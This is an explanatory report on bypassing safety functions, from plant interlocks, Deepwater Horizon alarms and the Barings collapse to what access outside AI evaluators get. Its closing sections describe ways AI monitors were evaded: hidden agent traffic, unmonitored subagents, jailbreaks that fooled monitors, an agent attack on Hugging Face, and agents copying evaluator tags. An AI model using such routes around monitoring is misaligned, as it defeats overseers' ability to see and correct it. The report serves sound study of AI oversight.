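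The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia criticised the dependence of NASA's safety organisation on the shuttle programme for resources. It recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a related rule for quality assurance staff at reactors. An owner can reorganise them without prior approval if they keep enough authority and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

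### Do these arrangements reduce accidents?

Lochbaum believes that the measures for infrequent tests have reduced how often workers mistakenly operate the wrong equipment or skip steps. He gives no figures and acknowledges that nobody can count the mistakes the measures prevented. A comparison would be difficult anyway, because the licensed-operator rule applies to every US power reactor, so there is no similar group without it.

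The case histories show how these arrangements can fail, but not whether they work on average, since a test that goes smoothly seldom gets a report. After the February event, Millstone's owner retrained its crews, put senior managers in the control room and brought in outsiders to help find the causes. That November the unit had a similar event, which NRC's *1Q/2013 Inspection Findings* (2013) lists as a repeat. The NRC had been giving much the same advice for two decades. After a reactor at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois shut down during a turbine test, NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-04* (1991) recommended careful planning, training and good communication, but did not require any of them.

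Rocket ranges have a good record of protecting the public, and safety officers have ended flights that were plainly out of control. But ranges also launch over the sea and clear people from the danger area, so we can't tell from the record how much the officers' independence contributes. The support for NASA's three kinds of independence is mainly professional consensus, informed by investigations such as the one into Columbia. Engineers in these industries broadly agree that whoever wants a test finished should not be the only person able to stop it. They have good reasons for this from past accidents, but they have not measured how many accidents the separation prevents.

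## Who may switch off an alarm or interlock, and on what terms?

Refineries and chemical plants routinely disable protections such as interlocks and alarms, because technicians have to test and repair them and cannot shut down the whole plant each time. An interlock acts without human help, for example by closing the inlet valve when a tank is nearly full. An alarm only alerts an operator, so it protects nothing unless the operator responds. Plants follow different rules for disabling the two.

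### Bypassing an interlock

IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the standard for interlocks and other automatic safety functions in process plants. It covers the sensors, the controller that reads them, and the valves or switches that act. Instrumentation Tools, a training site for instrument engineers, defines bypassing to include overriding, inhibiting or disconnecting a device. Clause 16.2.4 of the standard, reproduced in a manual from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, allows a plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and "provide adequate risk reduction".

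Suppose a technician wants to check the level sensor on a petrol tank during a delivery. A high reading during the check would make the interlock close the inlet valve and halt the delivery, so the technician requests a bypass, stating the reason and how long the job will take.

Someone then has to work out what could go wrong in that time. Instrumentation Tools recommends identifying all the side effects of a bypass, including the size of the area affected, and estimating how long it will last. For the tank, the assessor needs to know how fast the level can rise and whether anything else would stop the flow. If the same sensor feeds the operator's display, the check will also remove the reading a person would use in place of the interlock.

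A second person, often the shift supervisor, decides whether the bypass can go ahead. Clause 16.2.4 covers the analysis and the compensating measures, but not who signs, so a plant usually relies on its own procedures to stop technicians from approving their own requests. Technicians who want to finish a job have an incentive to think the risk is small. A shift supervisor with a production target may have the same incentive, so some companies send longer or riskier bypasses to a manager outside the shift.

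The substitute protection might be an operator who watches a separate gauge and can close the valve by hand. This only works if the operator has no other job at the time and can act fast enough. An operator who needs three minutes to close the valve is not a substitute if the tank could overflow two minutes after the gauge reads high.

Every bypass also needs a time limit. The safety consultancy Kenexis, discussing sections 11.8.4 to 11.8.6 of the standard, advises that a device should never stay in bypass indefinitely. The clauses in Schneider Electric's manual require the plant to tell operators the maximum time allowed and to give them procedures to follow before and during the bypass, and before removing it. At Chernobyl, staff left the emergency cooling off while the test was postponed. An expiry time would at least have prompted them to consider whether to turn it back on.

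The next shift must be able to see when an interlock is off. According to Instrumentation Tools, good bypass management includes a signal that shows each active bypass, a way to track them all, and audits of whether staff used them properly.

Switching the bypass off does not prove that the interlock works, because the technician may have left a wire loose or a valve closed. Someone should simulate a high level and check that the inlet valve responds. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, British investigators found that the switch that should have stopped the filling could not work. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but staff had not understood what the padlock was for and had not fitted it.

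### What a day in bypass costs

Engineers rate a safety function by how much it reduces risk. Designers aim to cut the risk by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 (Wolters Kluwer, 2017). A demand is an occasion when the function has to act, such as when a tank is about to overflow.

Take a function that fails on 1 demand in 100, and so reduces risk by a factor of 100. The plant bypasses it for 24 of the 720 hours in a month and puts nothing in its place. For 96.7% of the month the function fails on 1 demand in 100, and for the other 3.3% it fails on every demand. Its average probability of failure is therefore

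0.01 × 0.967 + 1 × 0.033 = 0.043

and its risk reduction is 1 divided by 0.043, or about 23. One hour in bypass carries as much risk as 100 ordinary hours, so this single day adds as much as 100 days of normal running.

A substitute or a shorter bypass recovers most of the loss. If an operator watching a separate gauge catches nine demands in ten during those 24 hours, the average factor rises to about 77. Cutting the bypass to two hours, with no substitute, raises it to about 78.

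All these figures assume that demands arrive evenly through the month. Maintenance staff can often reduce the risk by choosing a quiet time, such as switching off an overflow alarm when nobody is filling the tank. Testers usually face a higher risk than the figures suggest, because many tests push equipment towards the conditions that the protection exists to prevent.

Suppose that demands come ten times as often during the 24 hours of the test. About a quarter of the month's demands then fall within the bypass, and the risk reduction drops from 23 to less than 4. With the extra demands from the test included, the plant should expect about 34 times as many failures as in a month with neither a test nor a bypass. A test of an AI model's hacking ability is an extreme case, because the evaluator asks for the behaviour that the disabled classifier would block.

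The monthly average also makes a bypass look safer than it is. The average risk reduction factor is 23, but during the 24 hours of bypass it is 1. Clause 16.2.4 requires adequate risk reduction while the device is in bypass, so good performance in the rest of the month doesn't count.

### Silencing an alarm

The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. It became the basis for an international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014, and ISA revised its own version in 2016, according to ISA (2019). ISA's standard covers the alarms that automatic safety systems produce but leaves the design of those systems to IEC 61511.

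The standards distinguish three ways of silencing an alarm, which differ mainly in who decides and how the silence ends.

| Method | Who decides | Typical use | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator on shift | An alarm that keeps repeating while the operator deals with its cause | A timer restores the alarm |
| Suppression by design | Engineers, in advance | A low-flow alarm on a pump that staff have switched off | The alarm returns when the plant's condition changes |
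| Removal from service | Maintenance staff, with authorisation | A broken sensor that is waiting for repair | Someone returns the alarm to service |

Operators can shelve an alarm without a hazard study because the effect is small and brief. *Alarm shelving and suppression*, from the documentation for the control-room software WinCC OA, describes a shelved alarm as hidden from the operator but still active in the system until a configurable timer brings it back into view. Suppression by design is an engineering setting that stops the software from generating the alarm at all. It needs more care because one wrong assumption can hide a real fault for years. For example, if a pump's low-flow alarm is suppressed whenever the pump is off, and a faulty signal shows the pump as off while it is running, the operator will get no warning when it loses flow.

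A plant should decide in advance who may use each method. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* puts this in an "alarm philosophy", a document that covers roles and responsibilities, alarm priorities and shelving.

Two actions that are each permitted can be dangerous together. Suppose a plant bypasses the interlock on a petrol tank and relies instead on an operator to respond to a high-level alarm. An hour later, another operator shelves that alarm because it is annoying. Both operators have followed the rules, but the tank now has no protection. The plant can prevent this by blocking operators from shelving any alarm that replaces a bypassed interlock.

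### The inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

An explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, after gas and oil surged up from the well. Transocean owned the rig and BP had hired it. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that staff had deliberately silenced some of its alarms.

According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the technician said it was standard practice to keep some detectors in "inhibited" mode. An inhibited detector that found gas would still report it to the control panel, but no alarm would sound. He said the detectors were inhibited because false alarms woke the crew. Claims Journal (2010) quotes him as saying that managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning".

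Williams said he had discovered the setting about a year before the explosion. He reported it to his supervisors, who told him their orders were to leave it alone, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. WSWS (2010), a socialist news site, adds that he named managers up to the offshore installation manager as having authorised it. If he was right, the rig's top management had approved the setting, but it still lacked most of what a bypass permit provides, including an expiry date.

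According to the Coast Guard, when a detector on the rig found gas or fire, alarms appeared in three control rooms, and someone in one of them had to manually sound the general alarm, which calls the whole crew. The general alarm therefore depended on a person's decision, whether or not anyone had inhibited the detectors. This account is more complicated than many news reports, which said that the general alarm had been disabled.

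Transocean denied that anything was wrong. It first released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an inspection report from that April, which had found no inhibited gas detectors except units being serviced. That finding is hard to reconcile with Williams's testimony. *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon* (Dittrick, 2011) describes the company's June 2011 response to a draft of the Coast Guard's report. Transocean said that the alarm system had been fully functioning and that a person had sounded the general alarm after the gas detectors alerted the bridge. It also defended having a person sound the alarm, arguing that automatic general alarms go off falsely so often that people get hurt responding to them and eventually stop taking them seriously.

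WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion. But the bridge officer on watch knew of several gas alarms before the first explosion. She had the controls for the general alarm and for an emergency shutdown of the engines. The engines could have ignited the gas, but she did not shut them down because nobody had trained her to or given her a procedure for it. Shutting them down would also have been dangerous, because they held the rig in position over the well.

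It is also unclear whether an earlier general alarm would have saved anyone. The crew members who died were last seen around the drill floor and in the mud pump room, close to the escaping gas, and the drilling crew already knew the well had a problem. The flag state's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator, 2011) attributed the disaster to loss of well control, including a failure to react to several signs of trouble.

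The Coast Guard described another bypass that left even less protection. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, sat in an enclosure with raised air pressure to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, the panel was supposed to cut its own power so that a spark could not ignite the gas. Opening the panel's doors could also trigger this shutoff, so the crew had disabled it. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had been off for five years and that it was also disabled on Transocean's other rigs. A function that is always bypassed reduces risk by a factor of 1, which means it provides no reduction.

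People may not notice a bypass even when it is displayed. When auditors visited the rig in September 2009, a panel in the driller's cabin showed several faults and an override that together made the fire and gas detection system inoperable, but the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know this.

### Why people silence alarms, and why a ban fails

People who silence alarms often have a sensible reason. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime news site gCaptain, points out that a welding shop produces smoke every day and that steam from a shower may set off a cabin's fire detector. If a detector gives one false alarm a week and a real emergency sets it off once in 20 years, the crew will get out of bed for about 1,040 false alarms for each real one. Someone who ignores them all will get more rest, which matters on a drilling rig, and will be right more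 than 99.9% of the time.

Operators can also get too many genuine alarms at once. Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, they could not have read them all, let alone worked out which ones mattered.

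If managers forbid staff to silence alarms, nuisance alarms will keep sounding. Staff can still acknowledge alarms without reading them, muffle the horn or set the limits so wide that the alarms seldom trigger. These workarounds may never appear in a list of active bypasses, so managers may not learn of the problem. Shelving, which silences an alarm for a set time, at least leaves a record and restores the alarm when the timer runs out.

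The better remedy is to have fewer useless alarms. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) discusses ways to match alarms to what the plant is doing, because a reading that signals danger in normal operation may be harmless during start-up. Engineers can have the system adjust alarm limits as conditions change, or identify the first alarm when one fault sets off many. On a rig, they could move the detector away from the shower, or require two detectors to trigger before the cabin alarms sound. The Coast Guard's recommendations also addressed design, asking for clearer international guidance on how to arrange gas detectors and alarms, and on which shutdowns should be automatic when gas reaches a vital area.

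gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* describes the choice between automatic and human action on Deepwater Horizon as a "Catch 22". A computer could have shut down the power and sounded the alarms faster than the few people on watch, who were overwhelmed by the speed of the blowout. But a computer may also act when it should not, and people who have suffered from that are likely to inhibit it. Better alarms make both options safer, because the people on watch have less to sort through and fewer false alarms trigger the computer.

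### The battleshort

Armed forces use an openly known bypass called a battleshort, a setting that overrides features such as overload protection and heat cut-outs so that equipment doesn't shut down to protect itself. If a warship's gun stops in combat because its motor is too hot, the crew may die, so the navy would rather let the motor burn out.

NASA borrowed the battle short for the Apollo missions. Before a critical phase of flight, the flight director called for it and mission control locked its circuit breakers. Computers at tracking stations had a labelled switch that overrode their protections against high temperature, cooling failure and abnormal voltage. Staff used the switch for very short periods, such as Apollo 8's entry into orbit around the Moon.

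Mission control did openly, and for one particular event, what the rig's crew reportedly did habitually. A named person gave the order, and that person was responsible for the whole mission rather than for one team's convenience. The order made sense only because losing the equipment at that moment would have been worse than damaging it. Few tests meet that condition, since the people running them can usually stop and try again another day.

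## What do banks and software firms gain, and lose, by keeping these roles apart?

A bank's main protection against a bad trade is often the record of it, so whoever keeps the record can defeat that protection. Unlike a bypassed interlock in a process plant, this leaves no physical sign for an inspector to find. Banks therefore split the work between a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which checks them against the exchange's records, settles them and enters them in the books. Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, let one man run both offices in Singapore and collapsed on 26 February 1995.

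### How Barings lost £827 million

Nick Leeson was the head trader and general manager of Barings Futures Singapore. He was authorised to arbitrage futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. He was supposed to buy on one exchange and sell the equivalent on another when their prices differed slightly. The two positions offset each other, so a fall in the market should cost the bank almost nothing. Leeson also took positions that were not offset, and lost money on them for two and a half years.

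Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later court case, describes how he hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. At the end of a day, he moved any unmatched positions into it. He also adjusted the prices of legitimate trades so that they looked more profitable, which increased the account's hidden loss by the same amount. In most months from February 1993, he arranged a false entry that brought the account to zero at the month end, then reversed it the next day. He kept the account out of the trading reports sent to London.

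A trader without control of the back office could have placed the same bets, but someone else would have compared the exchange's statements with Barings' books and probably found the unauthorised positions.

Losing positions also need cash, because an exchange demands deposits to cover them. Leeson first used surplus deposits from customers. By early 1994 he needed more, so he asked Barings' London office for dollars without linking them to any particular customer, and the office paid. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that nobody had independently checked these requests or tried to match them to known trades (Hansard, 1995). Barings' managers generally thought the money was being lent to clients, but they did not ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral.

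The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's capital at about £350 million, so Barings might have survived if it had found the loss then. Within two months, the Japanese market had fallen and the loss had reached £827 million. Closing the remaining positions raised the loss to £927 million. About a quarter of the total arose on a single day.

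### The warnings, and a judge's doubt

Barings had been warned about Singapore from the start. *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings* (Mahmood, 1995) quotes a March 1992 letter in which the bank's most senior executive in Singapore feared that it was setting up a structure that would prove "disastrous". In August 1994 internal auditors found the individual controls satisfactory but pointed out that Leeson could override them, since he could start a transaction and then have it settled and recorded as he wished. They recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, letters from the Singapore exchange mentioned account 88888, but managers did not follow them up adequately.

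The Board of Banking Supervision, which ran the official inquiry, thought the profits alone should have made managers suspicious. At one point, a supposedly low-risk business brought in over 60% of the revenue from Barings' derivatives operations worldwide. Managers also had a personal reason not to look too closely, because bonuses made up about three quarters of a director's pay and depended on profits.

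In 2003, a High Court judge in London was less troubled by Leeson's double role when ruling on whether the Singapore company's auditors had been negligent in 1992 and 1993. The judge found that small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both offices, and that this increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. The judge was more critical of how Barings had supervised Leeson. The damages for losses in the first four months of 1994 were cut by 80% because of the company's own fault.

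The judge's view is a useful corrective, because a small office may not be able to afford two heads. But someone outside the office then has to make the comparison a second head would have made. Barings divided this supervision among so many managers that none accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994.

The court also found that the auditors' procedures would have detected unauthorised trading unless someone had fraudulently set the balance to zero. Leeson was able to do that because he controlled the books.

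### Who checks a bank's models, and may they change them?

Banks also employ validators to test their models, and this work is the closest precedent for AI evaluation. A bank might use a statistical model to estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. Before the bank relies on the model, validators check whether it works and where it is likely to go wrong.

For 15 years the main US guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. OCC (2011) says validators should generally be people who "do not have a stake" in the result and are not responsible for developing or using the model. Developers and users could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and made further checks. The regulators did not want banks to depend on challenges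 from users alone, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Leeson's profits had this effect on Barings' managers.

The model's owner had to give validators all the information they needed, and they examined the model's assumptions, its data and the evidence from its development. They could also feed it extreme inputs to find where it broke down. This carried little risk because a model of this kind only returns a number. If the bank had bought the model, the vendor might withhold the code. Validators then had to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models, much as an outside AI evaluator does with a public version.

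The guidance was less direct about whether validators could change the model. It required banks to let only "approved parties" alter the code and to log every change, but it did not exclude validators by name. Their exclusion follows from the requirement for independence, because a validator who rewrites a faulty formula becomes one of its developers, and someone else then needs to check it.

Validators had the authority to challenge developers and take their findings to more senior people. Control staff, who managed the validation process, could restrict a model's use. They could also grant a temporary exception to the usual validation, similar to a plant's bypass permit, subject to measures such as a deadline and limits on use. Internal auditors checked whether the whole system worked, but auditors who had done validation work could not take part in that assessment.

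US regulators withdrew this guidance on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They still want objective experts to challenge each model, with enough independence and standing to get it changed. But they now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than" on how the bank organises its risk management. The 2011 version already judged independence by actions and outcomes, so this change is smaller than it looks. However, the new text omits the sentence about having no stake in the result, the control staff's authority to restrict models and the rule about who may alter the code.

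The regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about how banks use these systems. Bank validation is still a useful precedent for AI evaluation, but SR 11-7 has been withdrawn, and its replacement does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

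### What the software rules forbid

Two sets of security rules deal with separation in software. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard that companies can be certified against. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written mainly for federal agencies. The table covers two controls from each, using the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and the fifth revision of SP 800-53.

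| Control | What it forbids | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, 8.31 | Developing, testing and running the live service without separating and securing the three environments | How to separate them, and how strongly |
| ISO/IEC 27001, 5.3 | Giving one person duties that conflict | Which duties conflict |
| SP 800-53, AC-5 | Access rights that undermine the separation of duties the organisation has chosen | Which duties to separate |
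| SP 800-53, CM-4(1) | Making a change to the live system before analysing it in a separate test environment | Whether the separation is physical or logical, and how strong a logical barrier must be |

These rules are looser than they appear. A company can leave out an ISO control if it justifies the omission. AC-5 has little effect until the organisation lists the duties to be separated, and a careless organisation can write a short list. NIST's commentary gives one example that bears directly on monitors: security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. In NIST's standard selections of controls, AC-5 applies to systems where a failure would have at least a moderate impact, while CM-4(1) applies only where the impact would be high.

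ISO gives more specific advice in a companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, which says no single person should be able to change both the development and the production environments without prior review and approval. ISO advises organisations too small to split duties to consider monitoring, audit trails and closer supervision instead, all of which could have helped Barings in Singapore.

CM-4(1) has a narrower purpose than its title, "Separate Test Environments", suggests. NIST intends it to keep test activity from affecting the live system and live data from leaking into the test. Both aims protect the organisation that runs the test. A sandbox isolated from the developer's services but open to the internet could satisfy the control, and an AI agent inside it could still reach an outside party's computer.

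### Does outside approval make software safer?

Many software companies have moved away from using one team to build a service and another to run it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summarised his company's approach in 2006 as "You build it, you run it." Engineers who wrote the code are often the quickest to repair it, and they have a reason to make it reliable if its failures wake them at night. A company loses some of both advantages when it hands the software to a different department.

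Some companies also have a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to the live service. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* says companies may introduce one after a series of failures, or to separate duties. Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing changes, so it has a commercial interest in arguing against these boards. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It also argues that putting every change through the same process leaves too little attention for the ones that need it.

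DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google later acquired, gathers its evidence by surveying people who work in software. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) lists the four measures in DORA's first study in 2014: how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how long the team takes to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses to the surveys from 2014 to 2017.

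They found that teams needing outside approval did worse on the first three measures, while the share of changes that failed had no correlation with outside approval. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their conclusion that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes, adds that requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. That arrangement is the closest of the four to a bypass permit, and the surveys provide no clear case for or against it.

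DORA's 2019 survey of about 1,000 people had similar results. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and the researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

These results are good evidence that approval boards and slow delivery tend to occur together, but weaker evidence that boards cause the delay. Respondents reported their own teams' performance, and some may not have known their failure rates. Companies with old or fragile systems may already release changes slowly, and may set up a board because they have had failures. Even if the board then prevented some failures, the company could still look no better than one that had never needed a board.

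The surveys could not measure protection against rare disasters either. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 of them fail. If an outside approver stops one disastrous change every ten years, the failure rate falls from 10% to 9.99%. DORA reported failure rates in bands as wide as 0–15%, so it could not have detected the difference. A fraud like Leeson's might not appear in the data, because the software could have worked perfectly throughout.

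### Separating duties inside one team

*Accelerate* recommends combining peer review with a deployment pipeline, which is software that tests changes and installs them automatically. An engineer writes a change, and a colleague must approve it before it can enter the pipeline. The pipeline then runs the tests, installs the change in production and records who wrote and approved it. If engineers have no other route into production, none of them can write and release a change alone. This segregates the duties without a separate department, and may cut the wait from a week to an hour.

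The arrangement depends on someone outside the team controlling the pipeline's rules and logs, even if the team handles everything else. An engineer who can edit the rules could remove the approval requirement, release a change and then restore the requirement. If the same engineer can edit the logs, nobody may find out, and the team has in effect given one person both front-office and back-office roles.

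Peer review is also less independent than review by an outside approver might be. The reviewer usually has the same manager and deadline as the author, and may want the change released just as much. This is often acceptable for an ordinary software change, because the reviewer is mainly looking for mistakes and the team can quickly undo a bad release. It is less reassuring for an AI test with the safeguards off, because the team may be unable to undo what the model has done to an outside party.

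## What access and independence do AI evaluators have now?

AI evaluators mostly negotiate their terms with the developer, whereas a bank's validators work under a policy that sets out what they may see and who must respond to their findings. The terms for AI evaluators vary widely. Charnock and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access* that in 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 2026, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access to many of its internal systems.

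### Four kinds of evaluator

A developer's own test team usually has the most access and the least independence. Its members have company accounts and can access unreleased models, but they work for the same company as the people who want to release those models.

Contractors and other outside organisations usually test a version of the model before its release. They connect through an API, a remote interface that returns the model's answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. Some also get a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

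A government institute such as UK AISI often has about the same technical access as a contractor. It doesn't need the developer's money, but it relies on the developer's goodwill unless a law compels the developer to cooperate.

Embedded evaluators can examine how the developer uses and monitors its models, as well as the models themselves.

| Evaluator | Usually reads | Usually operates | Power to change or switch off | Who pays |
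|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Internal models, logs and settings | Test copies and internal tools | Depends on the company's internal permissions | The developer |
| Contractor | Outputs, sometimes the model's reasoning, and selected documents | A pre-release copy | May retrain the copy, or test it with safeguards off | Usually the developer |
| Government institute | Much the same as a contractor | A pre-release copy | Much the same as a contractor | Taxpayers |
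| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and some communications | Live monitors and internal models, within an agreed scope | Seldom specified | Varies |

An outside reviewer can also learn a lot without operating any systems. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A review like this cannot disrupt a live service, but the reviewer has to trust the company to choose the documents fairly and answer accurately.

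### From prompts to the inside of the model

In *Expanding External Access*, Charnock and colleagues sort model access by how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. It also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

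White-box access gives evaluators access to the whole model. They can see and alter its activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer. They can see its gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the model would affect the result. They can also choose the measure of success for further training.

The table below divides each level into what evaluators can see and what they can alter.

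| Level | Can see | Can change or switch off |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | Answers from the public version | Nothing |
| Black-box | Answers, sometimes the model's reasoning, and earlier versions from training | The classifiers that screen prompts and answers |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, some activations and the classifiers' responses | The model's behaviour, through fine-tuning, and the way it selects words |
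| White-box | All activations and gradients, and the classifiers themselves | The model's internal states and the goal of its further training |

Deeper access can make a test much more sensitive. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it, but one who can read log-probabilities would see the 0.1% chance in a single attempt. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can remove its trained refusals and see what it would do for an attacker who had done the same.

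These levels are a poor guide to how dangerous the access is. Being able to disable classifiers counts as black-box access, the shallowest level, because the evaluator still sees only prompts and answers. An evaluator with black-box access could therefore run an agent on the open internet with its classifiers off, while one with white-box access might study activations on a computer with no outside connection, which would pose much less danger to the public.

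According to the paper, the risks of deeper access are mainly to the developer's secrets. Log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and structure. Activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Evaluators who visit several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing these risks by keeping the model on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on site.

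They propose separating duties but do not specify which ones. One reasonable rule would require a second person for anything in the table's right-hand column that could affect a system outside the test. An evaluator could then retrain an isolated copy alone, but would need a second person to disable the classifiers for an agent with internet access.

Evaluators also need information and time. A developer might share only a list of its safeguards, add their error rates, or let evaluators test the classifiers directly. The least it might offer is an assurance. In one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results, which is useful to know but which outsiders cannot check.

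Evaluators who have about a week can mostly run tests they already have. They need more time to design new tests and repeat those that fail. In the meantime, the developer may change the model and release a slightly different version from the one they tested.

### Moving evaluators inside the company

Even white-box access to a model reveals little about the company that develops it. In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues argue that many risks now come from developers' internal use of AI, where agents write code, run experiments and sometimes access sensitive systems. To judge these risks, an evaluator has to know what permissions the agents have and whether anyone monitors them.

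In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks examining Anthropic's monitors. Besides the environment variable that could hide agent traffic, the employee found that the monitors covered only traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and missed calls from subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Basic jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's restrictions, reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors had a warning about the attack. Testing the model through an API would not have revealed these faults, because they were in the monitoring.

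Evaluators who work on site don't always get full access. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked at OpenAI in July and August 2026 to investigate an attack by its agents on the software company Hugging Face. The visit grew from two days to six as the investigators asked for more evidence. They still could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

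OpenAI later allowed a test of its monitors. METR announced on 22 October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks on the test and found several new vulnerabilities. Two such exercises at two companies are good evidence that embedded evaluators can find faults the developer has missed. They don't show how many faults remain, or whether evaluators would keep finding them after a year at a company.

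Charnock and colleagues want evaluators at the company continuously, because its models and monitors change too fast for occasional visits. They point to nuclear power, where the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each US plant, and to the largest American banks, where the OCC keeps examiners permanently on site. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they assess. Replacing them regularly would help, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified. The paper suggests that where rotation isn't possible, colleagues who work elsewhere should review the findings.

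It also proposes a route for findings that the company ignores. Evaluators would first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no such route. Anthropic did fix one fault, the unmonitored subagents, within 24 hours of METR finding it.

### Should equal access include the power to change things?

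*Embedded Assessments* mainly asks that evaluators have the same access as comparable employees. The developer would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would have to give that reason. This is a sensible rule for read access, because if a company's own risk assessors need certain logs to reach a conclusion, an outsider checking that conclusion probably needs them too.

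How much control parity would give evaluators over systems depends heavily on which employees they are compared with. Charnock and colleagues usually mean staff who assess risks or senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend. But they also mention "the team responsible for the system being tested". A risk assessor may only be able to read a monitor's logs, while the team that runs the monitor can edit its rules or turn it off. An evaluator with that team's permissions could disable the monitor they were evaluating and erase the evidence.

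The paper also presents parity as a way to apply least privilege, since it limits evaluators to what relevant staff can do. This works only if the company already limits its staff's access carefully. If too many employees can switch off a monitor, parity gives outside evaluators that power too, when they should be reporting the problem.

Little of the testing that Charnock and colleagues describe seems to require the power to change a live system. They want evaluators to send agent traffic through live monitors, try to fool them, and instruct models to attempt escapes from the company's own sandboxes, all of which counts as operating a system. When METR relabelled agent traffic to avoid monitoring, it changed a setting on the traffic, not the monitor. Anthropic repaired the subagent fault that METR found, so METR did not have to work on the monitor itself.

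The paper warns that evaluators' attacks on live monitors or sandboxes could set off false alerts or disrupt real work, and suggests that developers tag the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. An agent that learned to copy the tag might have its own alerts filtered out too, much as relabelled traffic escaped Anthropic's monitors. Developers could reduce this risk by continuing to record every tagged alert and having the monitor's owner compare the alerts with the evaluators' schedule.

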